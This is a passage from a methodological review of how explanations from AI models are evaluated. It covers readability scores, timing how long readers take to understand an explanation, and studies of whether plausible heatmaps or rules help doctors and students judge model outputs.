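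These percentages are much lower than in the Navy study, where a close relative of the Flesch formula had a correlation of 0.75 with passage difficulty and so explained about 56 per cent of the variation. The Navy researchers were predicting the average difficulty of passages they had used to fit the formula, whereas Crossley and colleagues were predicting how one student would do on one text, which also depends on attention, prior knowledge and the difficulty of the questions. A formula can therefore rank texts moderately well for a large group and still be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular patient will understand a particular explanation.

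Formulas do somewhat better at predicting people's opinions of a text. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), rank correlations between the Flesch-Kincaid grade and human judgments ranged in size from 0.15 to 0.58 across five datasets. Measures based on language models did better, reaching up to 0.73. However, judgments of how readable a text looks do not test whether the reader understood it.

Duffy and U'Ren tested whether improving a text's readability score improves comprehension, so their study is the most relevant evidence for a developer who plans to rewrite explanations. They simplified the words, the sentences or both in eight passages from a standard reading test.

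| Version | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.3 |
| Simpler words | 9.6 |
| Simpler sentences | 7.7 |
| Both | 5.5 |

Navy recruits read these versions in five experiments that varied the time allowed, the type of test and whether readers could look back at the text. Lowering the readability score by almost six grades had no practical effect on comprehension. Simplifying the words alone changed the score least but produced the one useful gain, which was limited to weaker readers who had to answer from memory.

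Duffy and U'Ren suggest that readability scores may predict the difficulty of existing texts because careful writers choose familiar words and short sentences, and also organize the material and give examples. Editing only the words and sentences improves the score without improving the organization or adding examples. Language models make such editing easy, so a developer who asks one for "grade 6" text may get a better score without a clearer explanation.

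### Explanations for different education levels

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could adapt explanations to their readers. Its benchmark contains 13,392 questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. Four models wrote answers for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. The answers explain facts about the world rather than a model's decision, but the task of matching a text to its audience is the same.

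| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

The table shows average Reading Ease. For three of the four models, the averages moved in the right direction, but the scores for different levels overlapped heavily. GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of about 14 at each level. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen high-school answer would score as easier than a randomly chosen elementary-school answer about a third of the time. When the researchers converted the scores to school grades, most of GPT-4's answers fell between high school and college, whichever audience they were for.

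Human raters also found the answers poorly matched to their intended levels. Acting as teachers, they read GPT-4's answers to 400 questions and judged which of the three levels each answer suited. The majority judgement matched the intended level about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It matched 79 per cent of the time for explanations that the researchers had collected from websites for 40 of the questions. Reading Ease correlated significantly with the level that raters perceived, so it had some value as a rough signal.

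In a second study, adults from each educational background judged whether an explanation gave them new information and connected it to what they already knew. The researchers used only GPT-4 answers the first group had judged suitable for their intended level. Even so, participants found them informative about 20 per cent less often, in relative terms, than the explanations from websites. For people with a graduate degree in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level answers met both conditions on only 19 per cent of questions. An explanation can therefore seem to be at the right level and still give its readers little they can use.

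The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models adapt their writing. The researchers also selected the website explanations themselves, which may have favoured the websites in the comparison.

### Readability scores in recent explanation studies

*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) used readability scores to support the claim that its explanations for students were understandable. The system predicts from five weeks of activity whether a student will pass an online course. LIME or one of two related methods identifies the behaviour behind the prediction, and a language model turns the result into advice.

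The researchers calculated Flesch-Kincaid, Gunning Fog and SMOG scores and counted grammatical errors. GPT-4o wrote the most readable text of the three language models they tried. Scores were similar for all three explanation methods, so the researchers concluded that the choice of method had little effect on how understandable the explanations were. But the same language models had written up each method's results under the same instructions, so similar word and sentence lengths are unsurprising. The methods could have given students quite different reasons without affecting the scores.

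Swamy and colleagues also report that 114 university students preferred the new explanations 89.5 per cent of the time. Each choice was between three new explanations and one older one, so choosing at random would have favoured the new ones 75 per cent of the time. The students also rated the new explanations as more useful. These responses are better evidence than the readability scores, but the study did not test whether students understood why the model predicted that they would pass or fail.

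*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses Reading Ease alone to measure clarity. In 18 laboratory runs, a person and a robot inspected computer drives together. Software compared all 153 pairs of runs and described the differences in template sentences, which a language model then shortened and simplified.

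For the most detailed descriptions, average Reading Ease rose from 48.2 to 84.6. The paper reports this as 76 per cent easier to read and comprehend, but nobody had tested comprehension. The percentage is also not meaningful, because the scale has no true zero. The same 36.4-point rise from a starting score of 10 would count as 364 per cent. The rewritten texts were probably easier, since they averaged 132 words instead of 1,789, but measuring how much easier would require a user study. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues acknowledge that a user study would give a fuller picture, at least of how the system responds to users' requests.

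They also checked whether the rewriting had preserved the meaning by comparing how often each word appeared in the two versions. Like Reading Ease, this comparison ignores word order. A rewrite that mistakenly called plan Y cheaper than plan X would have scored about the same on both measures as a correct one.

One rewritten explanation scored −147. The researchers found it very hard to read, with 941 words and many bullet points. With words of ordinary length, though, a score that low would require sentences of more than 200 words. The software probably treated long runs of bullet points as single sentences, so the score reflected the formatting as well as the writing.

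### Using a score to screen drafts

Readability scores are most useful for finding drafts that are likely to be too hard for lay readers. *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004) describes a study that applied SMOG to 107 sets of instructions for child car seats. The instructions averaged a tenth-grade reading level, which was too difficult for 80 per cent of American adults. This result is a good reason to revise the text, even though the study did not examine how the instructions were designed or organized.

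A developer can use readability scores to screen explanations for patients or loan applicants, then have a person revise the ones with the worst scores. Publishing average sentence and word lengths alongside the score helps identify what needs revising. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, found that summaries of scientific papers by the language model gpt-oss averaged grade 23.8, compared with 15.3 for summaries by researchers. They suspected jargon was the cause, but gpt-oss also averaged about 38 words per sentence to the researchers' 22, which would account for roughly six grades of the 8.5-grade gap.

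Scores for single explanations are less dependable because many explanations are only two or three sentences long. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of machine-written descriptions of art, describes Reading Ease as too coarse to grade such short texts and uses it only to compare models. When the researchers recalculated 150 scores, 18 changed, one by 6.7 points, because of how the software handled apostrophes. A developer should therefore use the same software throughout and compare averages over many explanations.

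Testing whether readers understand an explanation requires people from its intended audience and the layout, numbers and charts they will see in practice. For example, a patient could read that the model flagged a scan because of a marker on the film edge, then say what the model relied on and whether the explanation gave any evidence of disease. A patient who answers that the model found something wrong with the lung has misunderstood the explanation, even though it is written at a grade 4 reading level.

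## Measuring time to understand

Time to understand is the time a person takes to read an explanation or to answer a question with its help. Unlike a readability score, it requires participants, but software can record it automatically, and it doesn't depend on how hard participants think they worked. The result means little unless the developer states what participants were doing while they were timed.

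### Three clocks

Suppose a radiologist uses a system that shows a chest X-ray, the model's output and a short explanation. A developer could measure the radiologist's time to understand in any of three ways.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The explanation appears | The radiologist clicks to continue | Reading and rereading the explanation |
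| Answering | A question about the model appears with the explanation | The radiologist submits an answer | Reading the question and the explanation, and working out the answer |
| Deciding | The X-ray appears | The radiologist submits a diagnosis | Examining the X-ray, the output and the explanation, and making the diagnosis |

An explanation that takes 10 seconds to read could lengthen the diagnosis by 10 seconds, or shorten it by directing the radiologist to the right part of the lung. Reading time therefore cannot substitute for decision time.

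Published studies often don't separate the time spent reading an explanation from the time spent on a decision or task, or don't time participants at all. Of the 12 healthcare studies in which Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found a measure of speed, seven timed participants. Judging by the descriptions quoted in the review, all seven timed a decision or a whole task, and none timed the reading separately. An eighth study counted the steps needed to find an answer. The other four only asked for impressions, such as whether AI assistance had sped up the work. One of those four asked whether explanations had arrived "in a timely and efficient manner", which concerns the speed of the software, not the reader. The review groups all 12 under "efficiency", but it puts a questionnaire item about a radiology system taking "too much time" under cognitive load.

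A measured time can also include more than understanding. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 students used sets of rules to make predictions, and "response time" covered both understanding the rules and applying them to two cases. Students needed less than half as long with the new method as with two older ones. But the total does not separate the time spent learning the rules from the time spent applying them, which matters to someone who will learn the rules once and use them hundreds of times.

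### Longer rules and new concepts

Two early experiments tested how the content of an explanation affects answering time. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 online workers and analysed the answers of 452. Participants saw a description of an alien's circumstances, a meal that a machine-learning system had supposedly recommended, and if-then rules that served as the explanation. They judged whether the meal was consistent with the rules. A parallel version used medicines instead of meals. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge, and wrote the rules themselves to control their length and complexity.

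Much of the same team ran a larger version of the study, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They recruited 900 people, analysed the answers of 367 and added two tasks. In one, participants used the rules to choose a recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether a recommendation would become suitable or unsuitable if one of the alien's circumstances changed.

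In both experiments, the researchers measured the time from when the task appeared until the participant submitted an answer, and they analysed times only for correct answers. The ranges below cover the meal and medicine versions.

| Change to the explanation | Effect on time, 2018 | Effect on time, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to 3.8 seconds | +1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to 8.4 seconds | +5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
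| Writing a concept out each time instead of naming it | −11.8 to −15.3 seconds | −7.9 to −13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.1 to 2.4 seconds | +0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

People were faster with rules that repeated a full phrase than with rules that replaced it with a named concept. For example, one set of rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used the single word, while another repeated the full phrase each time. The researchers had expected the named concepts to save time. Most readability formulas would also have given those rules better scores, because their lines were shorter.

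The estimated effect of length differs between the experiments. Going from two lines to ten added an estimated 26 to 30 seconds in 2018 but 8 to 9 seconds in 2019. Going from one new concept to five added an estimated 18 to 34 seconds in 2018 and about 24 seconds in 2019. A developer can be fairly confident that extra lines and concepts slow people down, but should not rely on the exact figures.

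Accuracy changed much less than response time. In the 2019 paper, no change to the explanation affected accuracy significantly. In the 2018 paper, few changes did, though in the tasks about medicines, extra lines lowered accuracy and extra concepts raised it. The researchers had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people probably coped with harder explanations by slowing down. In pilot studies where participants had to hurry, accuracy was much lower. The same difficulty can therefore appear as extra time or extra errors, depending on the instructions.

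Participants were mostly less satisfied when tasks took longer. In the 2018 study, lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten lowered ratings by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Lage and colleagues caution that online workers may prefer quick tasks because finishing sooner raises their hourly pay.

The type of question affected response time as much as many of the changes to the explanation did. In a 2019 study, participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed circumstance than to choose a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Response times therefore cannot be used to compare two explanations that were tested with different types of questions.

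These experiments could not test faithfulness, because there was no real model and the rules determined the right answer. A developer with a real model should score participants' answers against the model's outputs. Otherwise, participants could answer quickly and score perfectly by applying rules that the model does not follow.

### Counting the parts of a chart

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to estimate a chart's reading time before anyone reads it. The method applies to models that calculate a separate contribution for each feature and add them together. The chart needs a curve when a contribution rises and falls as the feature increases, but a "lollipop" (a dot on a stem that marks the feature's weight) is enough when the contribution rises or falls in proportion to the feature.

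The method counts visual chunks, the pieces a reader is likely to divide the chart into. A curve starts a new chunk at each peak or trough, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. To calibrate the counts, the researchers showed each of 305 people one of 27 charts to memorize and recorded how long they studied it before clicking "next". They then estimated how much each item added to the logarithm of reading time.

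| Item in the chart | Added to log reading time | Relative to one chunk of a curve |
|---|---|---|
| One chunk of a curve | 0.039 | 1.0 |
| A straight-line graph | 0.071 | 1.8 |
| A lollipop | 0.048 | 1.2 |

A chart with one four-chunk curve and five lollipops therefore has a load of 4 + 5 × 1.2 = 10. Drawing the same five features as straight-line graphs would raise it to 4 + 5 × 1.8 = 13.

The relative weights in the table come from the paper's estimates, but the paper gives lollipops a weight of 0.686, which appears to be a slip because it is close to the ratio of a lollipop to a straight-line graph. A developer who used that figure would give lollipops little more than half the weight the estimates imply. The estimates are also rough, since the counts, age and how well people remembered the chart together explained 34 per cent of the variation in log reading time.

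Software then generates many simpler versions of the model by dropping the least informative features, turning some curves into straight lines and smoothing the rest. The developer chooses a version that balances the estimated load against accuracy in predicting real outcomes. The chart describes this simplified model faithfully, but if a more complex model still makes the predictions, the chart may leave out part of what that model does.

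In the main study, 398 people each studied one of three charts about house prices, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 381. One chart used only lollipops, one showed the full set of curves, and one used a mixture chosen with COGAM. Participants memorized their chart and redrew parts of it. Later, with the chart in view again, they calculated how changing a feature would change the price.

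People read the mixed chart about as quickly as the lollipops and faster than the curves, and they remembered the curves least well. But their calculations were most accurate with the curves and least accurate with the lollipops. One participant complained that the lollipops' multipliers left readers too much maths to do. A developer who wanted people to work out the effect of a change would have chosen the wrong chart if they had considered only reading time.

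Self-rated mental effort did not differ significantly between the charts. It averaged 5.77 out of 7, perhaps because memorizing any of them was hard. The results for ease of understanding are unclear, because the lollipops and the mixed chart were rated easier than the curves in the reported test, but the lollipops were the hardest according to the summary. The participants were better than most people at reading charts, since only 21 per cent of those who attempted the study passed the screening test.

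### Rules compared with weights

The time an explanation takes also depends on how people choose to use it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while using explanations, and identified seven reasoning strategies. For example, students who saw a weight for each feature could estimate the total, while those who saw a decision tree could follow its branches from one threshold to the next.

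The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person using an explanation. For each question, CoXAM selects a strategy by balancing how likely it is to give the right answer against how long it takes. It can therefore represent someone who makes a quick estimate because a full calculation isn't worth the effort.

To test CoXAM, the researchers ran 27,600 trials in which 340 people either predicted how a model would classify wines or mushrooms, or changed one feature to alter the model's output. Weights helped most with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less regular. People predicted the model's output significantly less accurately when they had to remember the rules instead of reading them, but not when they had to remember the weights. CoXAM reproduced most of these results and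 matched people's answers better than several standard machine-learning models did.

A developer should therefore not assume the format that worked best on one dataset will work best on another. Tests should also match the conditions of use, including whether the explanation stays on screen. A simulation such as CoXAM could help narrow down the formats to test. However, it requires an assumption about how much people value speed over accuracy, and a doctor making a diagnosis may weigh them differently from a volunteer classifying mushrooms.

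### Combining speed and accuracy

Because people can trade accuracy for speed, a time is hard to interpret without the matching accuracy. Suppose that a developer tests two explanations with a yes-or-no question about the model and gets these invented results:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 12 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Correct answers | 60% | 90% |
| Time ÷ accuracy | 20.0 | 22.2 |
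| Percentage points above guessing | 10 | 40 |

Dividing time by accuracy gives the time spent per correct answer. A does better on this measure, even though it helped people very little compared with guessing, which would produce 50 per cent correct answers. Someone who guessed after one second without reading anything would score 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 seconds per correct answer and easily beat both.

A simple correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess. If a share *k* of them know it, the share of correct answers is *k* + (1 − *k*) / 2. Solving for *k* gives 20 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. The time per known answer is then 60 seconds for A (12 ÷ 0.2) and 25 seconds for B (20 ÷ 0.8), which reverses the ranking. The correction is approximate because people may be partly informed. Publishing time and accuracy side by side lets readers judge the trade-off without relying on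 a formula.

Analysing times only for correct answers does not remove lucky guesses. Under the same assumption, 100 answers with A would include 20 from people who knew the answer and 40 lucky guesses, so two-thirds of the times for correct answers would come from guessing. Guessing was less of a problem in the alien experiments because the researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice questions.

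The better choice also depends on how serious an error is. Over 100 questions, A would save about 13 minutes but produce 30 more wrong answers.

### What short and long times can mean

A short response time may mean an explanation is clear, but people also answer quickly when they skim. Narayanan and colleagues report that a substantial proportion of their recruits rushed through the experiment to get paid. Prior knowledge can shorten times too, since an experienced cardiologist may recognize the disease and barely glance at the explanation.

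When a study times decisions, the fastest users may be those who accept the model's output without checking it. This could explain why Herm's participants were fastest with the explanation that outlined the relevant area of the X-ray. A long time, like a high cognitive-load rating, may reflect either confusion or careful checking. One study in the healthcare review measured how long people took to agree or disagree with a system, and warned that this "does not measure performance", although it may be related to engagement or effort.

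Response times also depend on the cases. In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023), participants took longer over longer texts in all three experiments and tended to respond faster when the model was more certain of its classification. An explanation tested on short, clear-cut cases would therefore seem quicker to understand than one tested on long, ambiguous cases. A fair comparison needs to use the same cases for both explanations.

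As with cognitive-load ratings, separating results for right and wrong model outputs can help explain why people take as long as they do. If a radiologist takes 20 seconds when the model is right and 45 seconds when it is wrong, and catches most of the errors, the extra 25 seconds were probably spent on careful checking.

### Skewed times, practice and interruptions

Times are usually skewed, because a few people take far longer than everyone else. If five people take 10, 12, 13, 15 and 100 seconds, the median is 13 seconds but the mean is 30, although four people needed 15 or less. Abdul and colleagues analysed the logarithms of their reading times, which reduces the influence of extreme values. Averaging the logarithms of the five times in the example and converting the result back gives about 19 seconds. Since these averages can differ so much, a developer should state which one they used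 and ideally plot all the individual times.

To limit the effects of practice and tiredness, Narayanan et al. and Lage et al. used a tutorial, practice questions and random ordering, and asked each person only 10 to 18 questions. They also subtracted each person's average time so that slow readers would not distort the comparison. For a system that doctors will use every day, times after a week of practice may be more relevant than times from the first session.

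Response times include any interruptions, such as a phone call. Narayanan and colleagues excluded one person who had spent more than ten minutes on a question. Lage and colleagues excluded six who had spent more than five, assuming that something had distracted them. Such limits are sensible, but they can remove people who were genuinely confused, which makes a confusing explanation seem quicker to understand. The developer should set the limit before seeing the results and report how many people it excluded for each explanation. Software can record when someone switches to another window, which is better evidence of an interruption than a long response time alone.

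### Predicted reading times

Timing readers takes effort, so some researchers predict reading times instead. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eye-tracking records to predict how long people would spend on each word of a text. They had the language model GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without changing the facts, and compared the predicted reading times of the originals and the rewrites.

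| Average per article | Written by people | Rewritten by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 511.2 words | 496.4 words |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 milliseconds | 233.4 milliseconds |

The language model's rewrites used longer and less common words than the human writers' text, so each word was predicted to take slightly more time. The rewrites were also shorter, so their predicted total time was lower. A developer who published only the total time or only the time per word would give an incomplete comparison.

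All these times came from the prediction model, because nobody timed readers on the 496 pairs. When Cekini and colleagues tested the model on texts that people had actually read, its estimates of time per word were wrong by 15 to 16 milliseconds on average, more than four times the difference between the human and machine versions. Random errors would largely cancel out over 496 pairs, so the small difference could still be real. But the model was trained on data from people reading newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and encyclopedic texts. If its estimates are consistently too high or too low for machine-written prose, averaging more pairs will not correct the error. Cekini and colleagues call for studies with human readers.

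A developer could use predicted reading times to screen drafts of prose explanations, much like readability scores. The predictions have the advantage of accounting for each word's context, but they do not measure whether a reader could answer a question about the model afterwards. Deleting the model's main reason from an explanation would usually lower its predicted reading time.

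## Whether well-rated explanations improve decisions

An explanation improves a decision when it leads someone to reject a wrong output they would otherwise have accepted, or to accept a correct one they would otherwise have rejected. Plausible explanations can do this if they accompany correct outputs more often than wrong ones. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, people who trust plausible explanations will accept more wrong outputs as well as more correct ones.

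### Using heatmaps to detect errors

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can reveal a classifier's errors. They trained two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from a US hospital. They ran both on new X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding, such as an enlarged heart, counted as one decision. This gave 303,768 decisions per model, 86 per cent of them from the training hospital.

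The main analysis covered flags, cases where a model reported a finding. Between 47 and 66 per cent of flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site. For each flag, the researchers measured how concentrated the heatmap was on the chest, correcting for the size of the chest in the image. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct flag had a more concentrated heatmap than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 50 per cent means that concentration is no better than chance at distinguishing correct flags from wrong ones.

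| Site | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48.4% | 52.4% |
| Stanford | 48.7% | 53.6% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 52.2% |

The model's own confidence did better, at 61 to 69 per cent across the three sites. The researchers therefore tested whether concentration added anything to confidence. At the training hospital, they fitted a formula that combined the two, then applied it at every site. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, adding concentration changed the detection of wrong flags by between −0.023 and +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, they could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011.

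The largest fall was for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where concentration on its own had looked most useful. At the training hospital, among flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the formula treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated heatmaps were more often right, so the formula made error detection worse. Much of concentration's apparent usefulness in Hanoi came from differences between findings. For example, if flags for an enlarged heart are usually right and have concentrated heatmaps, concentration will seem informative overall even if it cannot separate right from wrong flags for that finding. Within single findings, the typical result in Hanoi was only 53 per cent.

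Refitting the formula with labelled cases from each site improved the detection of missed findings at the new hospitals by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and site, but did not improve the detection of wrong flags. For missed findings, a concentrated heatmap was a sign of an error, because the model had often found some evidence of disease but not enough to report it. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a hospital would do better to use its labelled cases to adjust the model's thresholds for reporting findings.

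In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it to 50.3 per cent. At the training hospital, selecting flags by heatmap concentration was slightly worse than keeping them all.

A likely reason is that a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease. The heatmap highlights it just as it would highlight real disease. More than 97 per cent of the convolutional network's flags had heatmaps at least as concentrated on the chest as an evenly spread map.

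However, concentration on the chest is a crude form of plausibility, because a heatmap over the wrong lung would score well even though a radiologist would notice the mistake. The study rules out a useful automatic check of this kind, but it does not show that experts' ratings are equally uninformative, because no radiologist rated the heatmaps or used them to make a diagnosis. The labels at the training hospital also came from software that searched radiology reports, so some flags counted as wrong were probably right.

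Comparing explanations with outlines of diseased areas comes closer to measuring expert agreement, and the results are mixed. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites its authors' earlier work on 16 explanation methods for a model that graded brain tumours. The share of highlighted features inside the tumour correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability the model gave to the right answer. But the paper also cites a test on brain tumours and knee injuries in which the explanations' plausibility did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions.

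### Plausibility ratings and neurosurgeons' decisions

The same paper analyses data from 35 neurosurgeons, who each judged whether the tumours in 25 brain scans were high or low grade. For each scan, they gave their own judgment first, then made a final decision after seeing the model's grade with a heatmap. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment.

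The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that matched the model's grade and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. Plausible heatmaps may have persuaded doctors to accept the model's advice, but the comparison is seriously confounded because agreement could instead have caused the high ratings. A neurosurgeon who had already chosen the same grade as the model would count as agreeing without having been persuaded, and would also be more likely to approve of the heatmap, particularly since they were rating its match with their own judgment.

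The paper estimates that heatmaps rated above 5 raised agreement with the model from 77 to 94 per cent, after adjusting for how easy each scan was. It acknowledges that the study could not separate doctors who accepted the advice from doctors who reached the same grade independently, and it calls the evidence indirect. Adjusting for how easy each scan was does not remove this confound, because two neurosurgeons can form different first opinions of the same scan.

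A better analysis would use only the cases in which the neurosurgeon's first grade differed from the model's, and check whether neurosurgeons switched to the model's grade more often when they rated the heatmap highly. Even then, someone who had already decided to switch might rate the heatmap more generously. The strongest test would randomly assign neurosurgeons to see a more or less plausible heatmap for the same output.

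### Plausible explanations of wrong predictions

If plausible explanations do persuade people, their effect depends on how often they accompany errors. The paper counted plausible but misleading explanations for the 16 methods on the brain-tumour task. Five versions of the model, with an average accuracy of 89 per cent, each classified 74 scans, giving 370 predictions for every method to explain. Plausibility was the share of highlighted features inside the tumour outline. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the probability the model had given to the right answer by more than 0.75. For example, an explanation with 90 per cent of its highlighted features inside the tumour would count if the model had given the right grade a probability of 10 per cent.

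Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations (rank correlation 0.84). This is largely because all 16 methods explained the same predictions, including the same errors, and a method that highlights more of the tumour will usually do so for wrong predictions too. The correlation would have been weaker if the more plausible methods had highlighted the tumour mainly when the model was right.

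A developer who chose the most plausible of these methods would therefore probably have chosen one with many misleading explanations. The evidence is limited, because only about 39 of the 370 predictions were wrong and the methods differed in faithfulness. Five methods with similarly high faithfulness showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a statistical test. The study also did not show these explanations to doctors, so it measured only how often they could mislead.

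### When people and models do better together

A doctor working with a model can do better than either one alone, but only under certain conditions. The paper derives these conditions with a simple calculation. Let *h* be the person's accuracy and *m* the model's. The person accepts a share *f*<sub>r</sub> of the model's right advice and a share *f*<sub>w</sub> of its wrong advice, and otherwise makes the decision alone. If the person is equally accurate on every case, their combined accuracy is:

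*t* = *m* × *f*<sub>r</sub> + *h* × [*m* × (1 − *f*<sub>r</sub>) + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *f*<sub>w</sub>)]

The first term covers the right advice that the person accepts. The second covers the cases that the person decides alone.

Suppose a doctor is 80 per cent accurate and a model is 90 per cent accurate. Over 1,000 cases, the model gives right advice 900 times and wrong advice 100 times. The table compares a doctor who accepts 70 per cent of all advice with one who accepts 85 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice.

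| | Accepts 70% of all advice | Accepts 85% of right and 40% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 630 | 765 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70 | 40 |
| Cases the doctor decides alone | 300 | 195 |
| Correct decisions among those | 240 | 156 |
| Total correct decisions | 870 (87.0%) | 921 (92.1%) |

The first doctor does better than they would alone, but worse than the model. Accepting more advice would raise the total towards 90 per cent, but never above it. The second doctor does better than both, because they reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

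This is the paper's main theoretical result. If plausibility alone determines whether people accept advice, and it is unrelated to whether the advice is right, the combination can never be more accurate than the better of the two. When the model is more accurate than the person, the combination does better than both only if:

*f*<sub>r</sub> > [*h*(1 − *m*) / *m*(1 − *h*)] × *f*<sub>w</sub> + (*m* − *h*) / *m*(1 − *h*)

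With the figures in the example, *f*<sub>r</sub> must exceed 0.44 × *f*<sub>w</sub> + 0.56. To beat the model, a doctor who accepts 40 per cent of wrong advice must accept more than 73 per cent of right advice, and one who accepts 70 per cent of wrong advice must accept more than 87 per cent.

Both results depend on the assumption that the doctor is equally accurate on every case. But the same cases may be hard for both doctors and models. If the doctor in the example were 20 per cent accurate on the cases the model got wrong, but still 80 per cent accurate overall, the more selective doctor's total accuracy would fall from 92.1 to 89.4 per cent, below the model's.

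The assumption can also make the theory too pessimistic. Suppose the doctor is always right on the easier half of cases and 60 per cent accurate on the harder half, while the model is 90 per cent accurate on both. A doctor who accepted all advice on hard cases and none on easy ones would reach 95 per cent, even though their acceptance would be unrelated to whether the advice was right. The gain would come from knowing which cases they find hard, and would not require an explanation.

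A developer can measure *f*<sub>r</sub> and *f*<sub>w</sub> directly by recording users' own decisions before showing them right and wrong advice. If a new explanation raises both by the same amount, it has made users trust the advice more without helping them tell right advice from wrong. The paper suggests telling users how often misleading explanations occur and also showing them an explanation for the model's second most likely answer. Seeing the second explanation could make users look for reasons to doubt the first answer, though the paper did not test this.

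### What experts and laypeople trust

*"How do I fool you?"* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) is an early demonstration that an explanation can lead people to trust a model without justification. In the study, 47 law students saw explanations of a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender. They were far more willing to trust the model when the explanation left out race and gender and cited more acceptable features. Such an explanation can closely reproduce the model's outputs if the features it cites are correlated with the ones it omits, so it can score well on the weaker kind of fidelity.

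Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated the effects of an explanation's faithfulness and its agreement with expert knowledge, which they call alignment. They recruited 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. In one task, participants saw chest X-rays showing either pneumonia or a collapsed lung, which the doctors could tell apart and most students could not. In another, the researchers taught only the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies, so the students were the experts. A third task, on two butterfly species that both groups had learned to tell apart, served as a control.

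For each task, participants saw four explanations, each supposedly from a different model with 97 per cent accuracy. Each explanation highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image and came with a faithfulness score between 0 and 1, set either very low or very high. Participants said whether they would recommend the model, on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much each quality raised the average answer.

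| Group and task | Alignment, when faithful | Alignment, when unfaithful | Faithfulness, when aligned | Faithfulness, when unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

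Alignment strongly affected experts' trust in all three tasks, even when the score indicated that the explanation was unfaithful. One doctor wrote that knowing the condition and seeing the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats". A computer science student who had just learned about butterflies behaved much like a doctor reading X-rays, so the effect seems to come from knowledge of the task rather than medical training.

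Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weaker. Only one of the four relevant tests was significant, and on X-rays the students' trust barely changed with faithfulness. The doctors' trust in aligned X-ray explanations rose more with faithfulness (0.82) than the laypeople's did in any comparison, although the doctors' result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper gives its corrected threshold as 0.0001, but the calculation it describes (0.05 divided by 36) gives 0.0014, which matches the results it marks as significant.

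The participants judged hypothetical models rather than treating patients, and the researchers drew the heatmaps by hand. Within those limits, the study suggests that experts may still trust a plausible but unfaithful explanation when a faithfulness score is printed beside it. Developers should therefore test faithfulness before experts see the explanations, rather than expect experts to take it into account.

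### Ratings as predictors of performance

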